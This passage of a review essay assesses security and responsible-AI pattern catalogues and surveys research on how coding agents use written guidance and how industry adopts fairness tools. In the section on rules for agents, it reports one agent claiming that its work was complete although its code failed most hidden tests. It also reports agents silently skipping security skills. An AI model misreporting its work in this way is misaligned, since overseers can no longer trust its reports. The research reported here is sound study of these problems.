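| Outdated encryption | Which method the program calls | Decide which data to encrypt |
| Wrong access rule | Whether each function has a rule | Decide who should have access |
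| Too much detail about a user's location | Whether the app requests an exact position | Decide how much detail the service needs |

Written patterns have the most to offer for the decisions in the last column, because they can describe the circumstances and drawbacks of each choice. However, the 32 student teams that designed a banking system had to make many decisions of this kind, and the researchers detected no benefit from patterns.

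Defaults and documentation can also spread mistakes to the people who rely on them. PyCrypto encrypted long messages insecurely by default, and its documentation described an outdated method as secure. Its latest version at the time of the experiment was from 2014. However, a library's maintainers can correct a mistake in one place, and programs benefit once their developers install the new version. Pattern writers have no such way to reach people who have already applied an outdated pattern.

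### Whether the pattern has to come first

Advocates of patterns can reply that tools and catalogues are not really rivals, because someone has to describe a solution before anyone can build it into a tool.

The case of SQL injection gives some support to the view that tools draw on documented patterns. Security experts had long recommended placeholders, and Kern presents the safe interface as a stricter form of that advice. Kern also calls the whole approach a collection of "software design patterns and practices". But databases offered placeholders before experts recommended them, and the advice can be given in one sentence, without a catalogue. The hard part was finding a rule that a compiler could enforce, which the usual wording of the advice did not contain.

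Memory safety fits the claim less well. Garbage collection, in which the language frees memory that a program no longer needs, is decades older than the first catalogue of software patterns. Kern traces the reasoning behind safe interfaces to the mathematical methods for proving programs correct that Tony Hoare set out in 1969. People did have to write these ideas down, but in research papers and programming languages.

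Gorski and colleagues' warnings come closest to what advocates have in mind. Each one is nearly a short pattern because it describes a problem, its consequences and a solution with an example. It appears when it applies, so the programmer does not have to find or choose it. However, the researchers took the content from an earlier study's classification of secure and insecure encryption methods, not from a pattern catalogue.

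The advocates are therefore right that somebody has to work out a solution and explain it clearly, but the explanation doesn't have to be in a catalogue, and its most important readers may be the few people who build the tools. They still need written guidance. After the near miss in CrabbyAVIF, the Android team began writing a new training module for developers who work on unsafe Rust, where the compiler checks less and programmers have to get more right themselves.

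## When the reader of the catalogue is a coding agent

AI systems now write much of the code that pattern catalogues were meant to improve. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These figures count proposed changes, not lines of code, and people may have revised some drafts heavily. The paper also cites a study in which 58% of agents' pull requests in popular projects got no explicit review, so a catalogue can influence that code only if the agent reads it.

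Agents may need written guidance more than people do, because by default they start each session without remembering the last one. Guo and colleagues showed three agents the security tests that their code had failed, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the faults. When the agents started a new session with another task prone to the same type of weakness, their code had that weakness in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. No agent saved a note about the fix unless the researchers asked for one.

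### How an agent receives a catalogue

Developers hand guidance to agents in three main ways.

| Form | What the agent has at the start | When it reads the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The whole file | In every session |
| Skill | A name and a short description | When it judges that the description fits the task |
| Rules behind a tool | A tool that returns rules on request | When it calls the tool |

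An instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in the project's main folder. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects that have one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 of these files that found security content in only 14.8%.

A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates. Like a pattern, a skill has a name, a description of when to use it and a procedure that should work, but it need not discuss drawbacks.

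### Agents overlook skills in a large library

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether agents find the right skill among many irrelevant ones. They took 82 tasks from *SkillsBench*, each with its relevant skills, and ran them with three openly available models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. With no other skills installed, the agents opened 73.6% of the relevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills also installed, they opened 27.4%, and in about half of the runs they opened no skills.

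When Liu and colleagues asked the same models only to choose skills from the full library, without doing the task, the models still picked out 73.9% of the relevant ones. The descriptions of the other skills seem to cause most of the trouble, because blanking them out largely restored the agents' use of the right skills. Adding a separate selection step before the work begins also helps. It raised GLM-5's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5% with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed. This step resembles the software that suggested security requirements to students.

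Smaller libraries cause the same problem. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that with 10 to 30 skills installed, agents' failures usually came from using no skill, and seldom from using the wrong one. Novices also struggled with a 2,500-page security catalogue, but they knew they were lost. An agent that ignores a skill may give no sign of it, even in its results. Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the relevant skills without distractors and 30.9% with 1,000 distractors, yet its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A company that monitored only finished tasks would probably not notice that agents weren't reading its security skill.

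### Agents that follow the rules and do worse

Agents generally follow the instructions they read. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used a program called uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But the files did not significantly change how often agents succeeded. The researchers ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects that had instruction files. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21), and files written by AI lowered it by 2 points (p = 0.37). The AI-written files also increased the cost per task by more than 20%, mostly because the agents explored and tested more. Many files contained project overviews that an agent could work out for itself. The experiment did not measure security.

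A rule can also do harm when an agent takes it too literally. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word file of rules and had them extend small web applications. One rule called for idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer who clicks "pay" twice a second time. Another told the agents to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for such keys. Three agents left the keys out, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added them, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

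Those 11 steps came from only four applications, because each later step built on the earlier mistake. Dhuri also ran each task only once per condition. The experiment could not show a benefit from the rules, because the agents wrote none of the faults it checked for, with or without them. It does show that conflicting rules need an explicit order of priority when the reader is an agent, whereas a person would reconcile them by asking a colleague.

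### Whether skills help agents finish their work

The best evidence that written expertise helps agents comes from *SkillsBench*. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of agent and model on 87 tasks in eight fields, from hydrology to office work. On average, the agents completed 33.9% of the tasks without skills and 50.5% with skills that people had written and selected. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

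This average probably overstates what a typical skill achieves. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each task came with suitable skills already chosen. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticises most existing evidence for relying on hand-picked skills, and proposes a test that would compare them with skills that agents select from an installed library.

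Short skills helped more than long ones. Compact and standard-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points respectively, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. These skills belonged to different tasks, so the longest may have accompanied the hardest work. Still, the result is evidence against pasting a whole catalogue into an agent's instructions.

Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, which is only four runs out of 54, so some of the drops are probably due to chance. After reading the records, Li and colleagues blamed skills that prescribed one elaborate procedure without explaining when it was unnecessary. Patterns have sections for that information, called context and consequences, and skill writers could add similar sections.

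Agents could not replace the human authors. When three agents wrote their own skills before starting work, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, and sometimes the skill stated errors as fact.

### Whether guidance makes the code secure

Code needs separate tests for whether it works and whether it is secure. A program that rejects every request passes any security test, so the useful measure is the share of programs that both work and withstand attack. *BaxBench* (2025) popularised this measure with 392 tasks, in which a model builds the server side of a web application and the researchers then attack it. In its 2025 results, even leading models rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

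*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks. The study then reran four other models with one extra sentence asking for secure code without plausible vulnerabilities.

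| Model | Works, no reminder | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, the one-sentence reminder added 15 to 21 points with almost no loss of function. The reminder contains no expertise, so these models must already have been able to write much of the safer code. A catalogue should therefore have to do better than the reminder, not just better than no guidance.

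The reminder hardly helped with faults that depend on an unstated policy. Without it, the six models avoided memory errors in 34.3% of attempts but avoided exposing private information in only 0.7%. With it, the three models that responded to the reminder avoided memory errors in about 50% of attempts but remained near the bottom on private information. Secure defaults also hardly help with faults that depend on an unstated policy.

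More detailed guidance can make code more secure but less likely to work. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, connected a Claude model to a collection of security requirements that Farinha had written and tested it on 59 short Python tasks. The share of programs that passed all security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the share that passed all functional tests fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The share that passed both rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, but this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

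On 28 of the *BaxBench* scenarios, the requirements raised the share of working programs that resisted every attack from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21). Most of that rise came from the drop in working programs. Some of the added failures were arguably not the program's fault. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to log in with "pass1". Farinha argues that such tests penalise good security, which is fair, but a customer whose existing passwords stopped working would also count it as a fault.

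### General advice and advice for a type of code

The most useful experiment for pattern writers varied how specific the advice was. Guo and colleagues took 27 Python tasks in which agents were liable to make a known type of mistake. They ran three agents, all using Qwen3.6, five times on each task with each kind of advice, or about 400 runs per kind. The published advice came from OWASP's list of 218 secure coding principles.

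| Advice given to the agent | Runs that produced working but insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that type of code | 16.7% |
| Advice written for the individual task | 6.9% |

Only the last two kinds of advice made a statistically clear difference. The published principles covered the fault directly in 19 of the 27 tasks, so the agents usually had the right knowledge available. Even perfect selection of principles by hand barely helped. The agents needed someone to specify where the principle applied and what the code had to check. Human readers of the Security Session pattern had a similar problem. Advice written for individual tasks worked best but is impractical, because its writer has to know the fault in advance.

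The one-line reminder had far less effect here than in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The difference may come from the models, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gained almost nothing. The tasks and measures differed too, so a reminder's effect on one agent does not reliably predict its effect on another.

### Rule sets written for agents

Security organisations have started to publish guidance for agents. In August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) released a guide to writing security instructions for coding assistants. It recommends concise, specific and actionable instructions, which fits the results on long skills and general principles. In the announcement, *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain that models learn from large amounts of insecure code, so developers have to ask for security. The guide also advises against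 the common practice of telling the model to act as a security expert, a point that the technology news site The Stack highlighted. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the guide.

Project CodeGuard is closer to a catalogue. Cisco released it in October 2025 and later donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. Its rules cover topics such as encryption, logins and user input, and they come in formats that several coding agents accept.

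In Cisco's study *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, Bartlett gave 2,717 programming requests to GPT-5, once with access to 22 CodeGuard rules through a tool and once without. Scanning software reported 415 problems in the code written without the rules and 264 in the code written with them, a reduction of 36%. The reduction was 39% on requests that Cisco had written to match the rules, and 59% and 29% on two outside collections of requests.

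Most of the code had no reported problems to begin with, and the share of clean samples across the three collections combined rose from about 90% to about 93%. Scanners also miss faults and raise false alarms, and Bartlett did not test whether the code worked. In one example, the rules led the model to read incoming data as JSON, a plain text format, instead of with Python's pickle, which can run an attacker's code. That is safer, but if the program at the other end still sends pickled data, the new version will fail, and a scanner will not detect the failure.

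### Testing one pattern many times

Researchers can measure the effect of a single pattern much more easily on agents than on people, because an agent can attempt the same task again in a new session, with and without the pattern, whereas a student who has solved it once is no longer new to it. The repeats are necessary because agents' results vary between runs. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) compared three identical repeats for each of 560 combinations of vulnerability and set-up, and in 22% of the combinations the repeats differed in whether the code was secure.

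The numbers are manageable. Suppose that a researcher wants to confirm that a rewritten principle lowers the rate of insecure code from 27.5% to 16.7%, as Guo and colleagues found. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual p = 0.05, each condition needs about

7.84 × (0.275 × 0.725 + 0.167 × 0.833) / 0.108² ≈ 228 runs,

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Farinha spent between $14 and $33 on each set of 84 *BaxBench* programs, or 17 to 39 cents per program. At those prices, the two conditions together would cost less than $200. Detecting the smaller effect of the full OWASP list, a fall from 27.5% to 24.2%, would take about 2,800 runs per condition and cost at most $2,200 or so. By comparison, detecting a moderate benefit in the banking experiment would have taken about 126 teams of students.

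The calculation assumes many different tasks, because runs on the same task tend to resemble one another. A thousand runs on one login page would show only what a pattern does for that page. By the same calculation, the experiment by Guo and colleagues, with about 400 runs per condition, was too small to reliably detect a gain of three or four points, so it does not prove the published principles useless.

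Because patterns are easy to test on agents, writers can also correct them. PRECEPT, a system built by Guo and colleagues, starts with published principles and runs an agent on practice tasks. It attributes each failure to one of four causes: a principle was missing, the agent did not open it, the agent misapplied it, or the principle was so strict that the program rejected legitimate input. The system then drafts a revision and keeps it only if results improve in new runs and the share of working programs is not clearly more than three points below that of an agent with no principles.

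One published principle concerned redirects, in which a website sends the visitor to another address. With the original wording, the agent's code redirected visitors to any address, so an attacker could use a link to a trusted site to send people to a fake one. With an intermediate version, the agent's code included a check, but it still accepted "//evil.com", which looks like a page on the same site but leads to a different one. The system used that failure to revise the check.

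After such revisions, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working programs were secure on new groups of tasks, compared with 81.9% for the best agent without help. The share of programs that both worked and were secure was 7.0 to 8.1 percentage points higher than with the original principles. The new tasks came from the same benchmark as the practice tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other software. The method also depends on good tests, and a revised principle can improve only what those tests measure.

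*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) applied the idea to finding faults in existing code. It tested 37 public security skills with four models on 100 faults in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for 14,800 runs. Revising the skills in response to the results raised the rate of fully correct detection on 100 other faults from 6.05% to 11.20%, but the agents still missed or misidentified almost nine faults in ten.

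### Whether stronger models need the advice

A sceptic can argue that catalogues for agents will soon be pointless, because models learn from the same books and websites that catalogue writers use, and a stronger model should already know the content. Some results fit this view. In *SkillsBench*, skills helped least in mathematics and software engineering, which are well represented in training data. The agents that Dhuri tested in October 2026 made none of the mistakes that the rules were meant to prevent, at least in applications of about a hundred lines.

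In *SkillsBench*, newer models from the same company did not consistently gain more or less from skills than their predecessors. With the same agent software, the gain fell from 11.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4.8, but rose from 16.8 points with MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 with MiniMax M3. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

The security of models' code has improved less than their general ability. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites a report by the security company Veracode, which tested more than a hundred models released over four years. Their code passed 56% of security tests, and the failure rate had hardly changed since the first measurements. That average includes weak models, and the best have improved on some tests. In published *BaxBench* results, Claude Opus 4.5 produced working and secure code 56.1% of the time without a security reminder, according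 to Farinha, and 68.6% of the time with a reminder that listed the weaknesses being tested.

Agents also do not always avoid the weaknesses they know about. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found that agents often recognised a risk and still wrote insecure code. The reminder tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that this gap can be widest in capable models, since the three models that completed the most tasks gained 15 points or more and the weakest gained one point. Written guidance helps these capable models more by prompting them to use what they have learned than by teaching them something new. A better-trained model might do that without a prompt, which would make general security advice unnecessary.

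A coding agent needs to be told an organisation's own policies, because no model can learn from public text whether a clinic's receptionists may see test results, or which of its systems must never send data outside. The lowest scores on the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* were for faults involving such policies. An instruction file of a few lines can state them, but the clinic's own staff have to write it.

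## Responsible-AI catalogues and what machine-learning teams do with them

Companies and governments use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for making AI systems fair, understandable, private, safe and accountable. They have published many statements of principles, but a principle such as fairness doesn't tell a developer what to build. Researchers have tried to give developers more practical help through checklists, guidebooks, software toolkits and at least one full pattern catalogue. These are the nearest equivalent machine-learning teams have to the catalogues that security engineers have had since the 1990s.

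### Sixty-three patterns from 274 sources

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers searched five academic databases for published solutions, using terms based on Australia's eight AI ethics principles. They also went through the first ten pages of Google results, because companies often describe their methods outside academic journals. After excluding works that only stated principles or dealt only with algorithms, they had 205 academic items and 69 others, mostly from companies and governments.

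They then turned recurring solutions into patterns. For instance, several papers protected privacy through federated learning, which trains a model on many users' devices without collecting their data, so the catalogue has a pattern called Federated Learner. A solution had to appear in the literature to be included, but it didn't have to be shown to work. The search ended in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the original patterns mostly reflect experience with older kinds of AI.

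The version from early 2023 has 63 patterns in three groups:

| Group | Patterns | Examples | Who would apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, for a whole industry | 8 | Regulatory Sandbox, Trust Mark | Regulators and standards bodies |
| Governance, for an organisation | 8 | Ethics Committee, Ethics Training | Senior managers |
| Governance, for a team | 8 | Diverse Team, Stakeholder Engagement | Development teams |
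| Process | 17 | Ethical User Story, Ethical Acceptance Testing | Development teams |
| Product | 22 | AI Mode Switcher, Ethical Black Box | Software architects and developers |

The published list actually names only 21 product patterns, so either one is missing or somebody miscounted.

A development team has no control over a quarter of the catalogue. For example, the pattern "Responsible AI regulation" calls for governments to regulate AI. Other patterns are close to slogans. "Diverse Team" recommends building a diverse team and warns that communication may become harder. Human readers may well need such entries rewritten for their type of system, as coding agents needed general security principles rewritten.

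Some of the most practical entries describe ordinary machine-learning engineering. Co-Versioning Registry records which data version produced each model version. Tight Coupling of AI and Non-AI Development puts data scientists and other programmers on the same schedule, since data scientists often don't know software engineering methods. Members of the same group have since published *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), which covers AI systems that act on a user's behalf. In one of its patterns, an agent asks people or other agents for feedback on its reasoning.

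### A switch for turning the AI off

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* is a typical product pattern. The context is that AI systems should support human autonomy, people's capacity to decide for themselves. The problem is how to let users turn the AI component on and off efficiently. The solution is a switch at the system's decision points that lets a user or operator choose, while the system is running, whether the AI takes part.

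The entry adds several other mechanisms to the switch. In critical situations, a person approves or overrides each decision before the system acts on it. A fallback returns the system to its state before a bad decision. A guard keeps the AI off unless predefined conditions are met, and a channel lets users report complaints and near misses. The benefits are greater trust and the ability to contest decisions. The drawbacks are that performance depends heavily on the non-AI parts and that repeated switching may disrupt a real-time system. The known uses are Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars and a Baidu minibus.

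In the insurer's case, a clerk could override the model on a single claim, an operator could switch it off after a storm brings in unusual claims, and a guard could reject claims in languages the model has never seen. This list is helpful for a team that had planned none of it, but the team must still decide who may switch the model off and on what evidence, and who will sort the claims in the meantime. Unlike the Simplex architecture, which switches to its backup automatically, the mode switcher relies on a person noticing the problem in time. The entry warns about switching in systems that need real-time responses, yet all three known uses are vehicles, which need such responses and don't resemble office software.

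Another product pattern leaves out the main warning about the older idea it adapts. *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, an earlier collection by Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), recommends Homogeneous Redundancy, which compares the outputs of several components of the same type to tolerate AI components that make bad decisions. The collection presents the pattern as an adaptation of N-version programming, although identical copies of a model will agree on the same wrong answer. It lists operating cost and slower performance as drawbacks but doesn't mention shared mistakes. An engineer with a safety background would spot the omission, but the catalogue is supposed to help people without that background.

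### Trying the catalogue on a bank's chatbot

The main published evaluation is a case study, *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). It follows the development of a customer-service chatbot through six stages, from planning to monitoring, and lists what could go wrong at each stage and which patterns would help. Most of the team worked at CSIRO, with one member at the bank Westpac and another at the software company Atlassian.

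At the planning stage, for example, the chatbot's name or tone might offend some customers. With the Ethical User Story pattern, the team writes down a need from a customer's point of view, such as an Indigenous customer's wish for answers in an Indigenous language as well as English. The team then uses the Verifiable Ethical Requirement pattern to turn this need into a testable rule that every response must be available in both languages. At the design stage, bank staff make up sample questions to train the chatbot, because records of real customer calls are hard to get. If the staff all have similar backgrounds, the samples will be narrow, so the researchers recommend the Diverse Team pattern.

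Their summary table recommends 20 of the 63 patterns. Only three of these are product patterns, although that group makes up a third of the catalogue. The team also added two patterns from the case, K-Fold Cross Validation and Blind Testing. K-Fold Cross Validation is a standard method, taught in introductory machine-learning courses, that tests a model repeatedly on data held back from training.

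Lu and colleagues conclude that the case demonstrates the catalogue's usefulness. It shows that people who know the catalogue well can find an entry for most of the risks they think of. But the researchers wrote the patterns, chose the case and judged the result themselves. They didn't compare the chatbot with one built without the catalogue, or report whether it treated customers any better. They also didn't test whether bank staff new to the catalogue would choose the same 20 patterns or give up.

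Interest in the catalogue appears to extend beyond CSIRO. The Australian Department of Finance includes it in *Resources*, a reference list for the government's framework on assuring AI systems. The catalogue's website, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, has added patterns for interaction between people and AI, and it matches the patterns to the EU's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in organisations. A compliance officer could use this matching to find a design that addresses a legal requirement. However, nobody seems to have published a count of the organisations that use the catalogue, or a study of the results in any of them.

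### What companies have adopted since 2022

There is much more research on responsible-AI aids in general. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 that collected evidence from people who work on AI in companies. Interviews were the most common method (106 studies), followed by surveys (28) and workshops (26).

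Use of these aids has grown. Before 2022, researchers often had to introduce their participants to fairness toolkits, and many participants had never heard of them. Since 2023, many have reported already using toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 at work. These calculate whether a model treats groups of people differently. Fairness testing used to depend on individual enthusiasts, and developers in one study discovered biases "by happenstance", but some companies now have dedicated procedures and specialist staff. Documentation has also become more routine, through forms such as model cards, which record what a model is for and how it performs. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

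In describing these changes, Deng and colleagues mention guidebooks, checklists, forms and toolkits, many from large technology companies, but not CSIRO's catalogue. Google and Microsoft are well known, and their aids often come with software that fits what the team already uses.

The trend is probably real, but its size is unknown. Interviewees are not a random sample, and as companies hire more specialists in responsible AI, researchers have more of them to interview. The most direct comparison comes from Vaast, who spoke to the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, so the results mostly describe Western companies. All nine reviewers had published studies of the kind they reviewed, and five work at Microsoft Research, part of the company behind Fairlearn.

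### Choosing the measure that passes

Wider use of fairness toolkits has led to misuse. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Balayn, a co-author of the review. In that study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

This works because fairness metrics can disagree. Suppose the insurer's model approves simple claims automatically. Of 100 claims from district A, 80 are valid, and of 100 from district B, 50 are valid. In both districts the model approves 90% of the valid claims and 10% of the invalid ones. The number of approvals is then

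A: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74

B: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 50.

The equal opportunity metric compares the share of valid claims that the model approves in each district. The share is 90% in both, so the model passes. The disparate impact metric compares overall approval rates. Their ratio is 50 / 74 ≈ 0.68, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the model fails. To equalize the overall rates without changing anything in district A, the model would have to approve 58% of the invalid claims from district B.

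The right metric depends on why the districts differ. If residents of district B do send in more invalid claims, equal opportunity is a sensible test. If past assessors wrongly rejected valid claims from that district, the records are biased and a test that relies on them will miss the bias. A team can't learn from a toolkit which explanation is true. The toolkit reports both metrics, and a team under pressure can nearly always find one that looks good.

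Charts that explain a model's behaviour lead to similar mistakes. Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each piece of input contributed to a model's answer. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted such charts without fully understanding them, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. Later studies up to 2025 found the same habit. In a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This seldom works, because the model can often infer sex from other details, such as occupation or working hours. It also leaves the team unable to measure how differently the model treats men and women.

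Deng and colleagues report calls for tools that explain what each metric captures, what it assumes, how it can fail and when it is appropriate. A short pattern attached to each metric could explain this when the number appears, much like the PyCrypto warnings, and would reach people who think they already understand the result.

### Why the advice stays unused

More than 100 of the 161 studies report that responsible-AI aids are too abstract for development work. Bughin surveyed over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that organisations struggled to apply large technology companies' guidelines, largely because the advice didn't match particular stages of their work. Most tools examine a finished model's output and offer little help with earlier decisions, such as which data to collect or how to supervise the people who label it. Practitioners in healthcare,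 finance and journalism want aids for their own field, because fairness raises different questions in lending than in a news feed.

More than 120 studies find that practitioners lack the knowledge to do this work well, including some people whose job it is. More than 120 also find that companies give it a lower priority than other AI development. These figures count studies, not companies, so they don't show how common either problem is. They do show that the two problems go together. If at least 121 of 161 studies report each one, then at least

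121 + 121 − 161 = 81

report both, which is half of the total. A catalogue supplies knowledge, so in those settings it would address only one of the obstacles.

When responsible-AI work has low priority, teams have to test for bias on a schedule set by whoever is launching the product, and often have time for only a superficial check. Leaders resist the work when it costs money or delays a release. Some practitioners told researchers that the work was turning into box-ticking, and others said that colleagues avoided it because other projects had more resources.

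Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in start-ups and small businesses understood why they should check for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. These firms resemble the ordinary ML teams that a catalogue for non-specialists would be meant to help. Large technology firms have specialists who can interpret vague guidelines for everyone else. Firms without such specialists need more specific guidance but have less time to read it.

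### Surveys from the catalogue's home country

The research firm Fifth Quadrant regularly surveys Australian organisations on how many responsible-AI practices they follow, and the government's National AI Centre has sponsored recent editions. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), organisations had adopted an average of 12 of 38 practices, while the most advanced group averaged 28.

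For the next edition, the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations. Only 23% had fully implemented human oversight, and many organisations overestimated their abilities, according to a Fifth Quadrant press release (2025). By then, CSIRO had offered AI Mode Switcher, a pattern designed to support human oversight, free of charge for more than two years. The survey's published highlights include no reasons why the other 77% fell short, so we can't tell which firms lacked a design and which saw no need for one.

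Since then, nearly 250 organisations have assessed themselves with an online version of the survey. Fifth Quadrant published the results under the headline *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Organisations that volunteer for such a test are probably more interested in the subject than most, so organisations in general may do worse.

The organisations reported all of these figures themselves. If managers overrate their own work as much as the developers in the health-service experiment did, the true share with working human oversight is well below 23%.

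### What practitioners found useful

Adapting general advice to a team's own routine seems to help people use it. Madaio and colleagues reported in 2024 that data scientists and product managers were rewriting fairness checklist items and building them into their existing tools. A few years earlier, such checklists had rarely become part of daily work. Practitioners also said that Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a guide for teams that design AI products, had helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked.

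Of the 161 studies, 19 proposed a new aid for a particular application, field or stage of development, and many of these involved practitioners in the design. Wang and colleagues worked with ten industry practitioners on Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms while they are still trying out ideas for a product based on a language model. Bogucka and colleagues designed a form for assessing an AI system's impact with developers and compliance specialists, who praised it for matching the EU's AI Act and being practical to fill in. Pattern catalogues rarely start from work with practitioners. CSIRO's started with a literature search, so its contents reflect what researchers and companies chose to publish, which may differ from the problems teams get stuck on.

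But a tool that fits easily into a team's routine may not change that routine. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, point out that these tools exist because the usual ways of developing AI don't produce fair or accountable systems. Yet designers promise busy users that a tool will need little or no extra code and hardly any reading. Some tools may work only if the team changes how it makes decisions. If a team rewords a checklist item until nobody objects to it, the item is easy to adopt but may no longer prevent anything.

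Regulation gives teams a reason to do responsible-AI work. Practitioners often cite legal risk when they ask managers for time and money, and companies have created policies and specialist jobs to prepare for laws not yet in force. European practitioners in the reviewed studies knew more about responsible AI than practitioners elsewhere and often mentioned EU rules. Privacy, which has had detailed laws the longest, was practitioners' top concern in all four studies that compared priorities.

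But legal pressure doesn't guarantee good work. In studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, which all have privacy or anti-discrimination laws, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave staff the support or expertise to carry it out. Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees and writes documents that satisfy a regulator without changing its products. The Nimrod's safety case failed in much the same way.

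### Evidence of use without evidence of effect

Nearly all of this research describes what practitioners do and think. Only two of the 161 studies (about 1%) were controlled experiments, compared with about 4% of the papers on security patterns. The comparison is a little unfair because Deng and colleagues included only studies with industry practitioners, which excludes any experiments that used only students. Still, with so few experiments, their review can establish that people use fairness toolkits more than before, but not that the resulting systems are fairer.

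Berman and colleagues found the same gap when they looked at the tools themselves. They identified 243 tools, removed those that were unavailable, too abstract or irrelevant, and chose 27 that covered a wide range of types. They then analysed 37 publications that evaluated or described these tools. Most of the evaluations focused on whether people found a tool usable. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool caused the change its designers wanted. For seven of the 27 tools, the researchers found no evidence that anyone used them, although they had tried to pick popular ones.

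The evaluations also tended to study people working alone. Participants opened a code notebook, followed a tutorial and examined a public dataset, often 1994 US census records. In one study, almost half of them could not correctly interpret what a model was doing from the tool alone. Even participants who succeed in such a session may fail at work, where they must persuade a manager to act on the result. One evaluation tried to include the team by telling participants they were its decision-maker and showing them a colleague's analysis, but no teammate could respond to their arguments.

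Some evaluators recruited only from the large technology firm where they worked, and others recruited computer science students. Neither group is representative of a three-person team at an insurer. Berman and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from education research, where schools have to test new curricula even as classes and teachers change. They acknowledge that this would be harder for AI tools, because software changes during a trial and companies seldom give researchers access. Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure. For example, a dataset documentation form is meant to reduce data misuse, but a company that adopts it may have no record of how often its data was misused before.

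## Which alignment practices could be written as patterns

CSIRO's researchers included solutions that appeared in the literature, whether or not anyone had shown that they worked. A catalogue of alignment practices for ordinary ML teams would need stricter rules, and three conditions for inclusion follow from how patterns are supposed to help.

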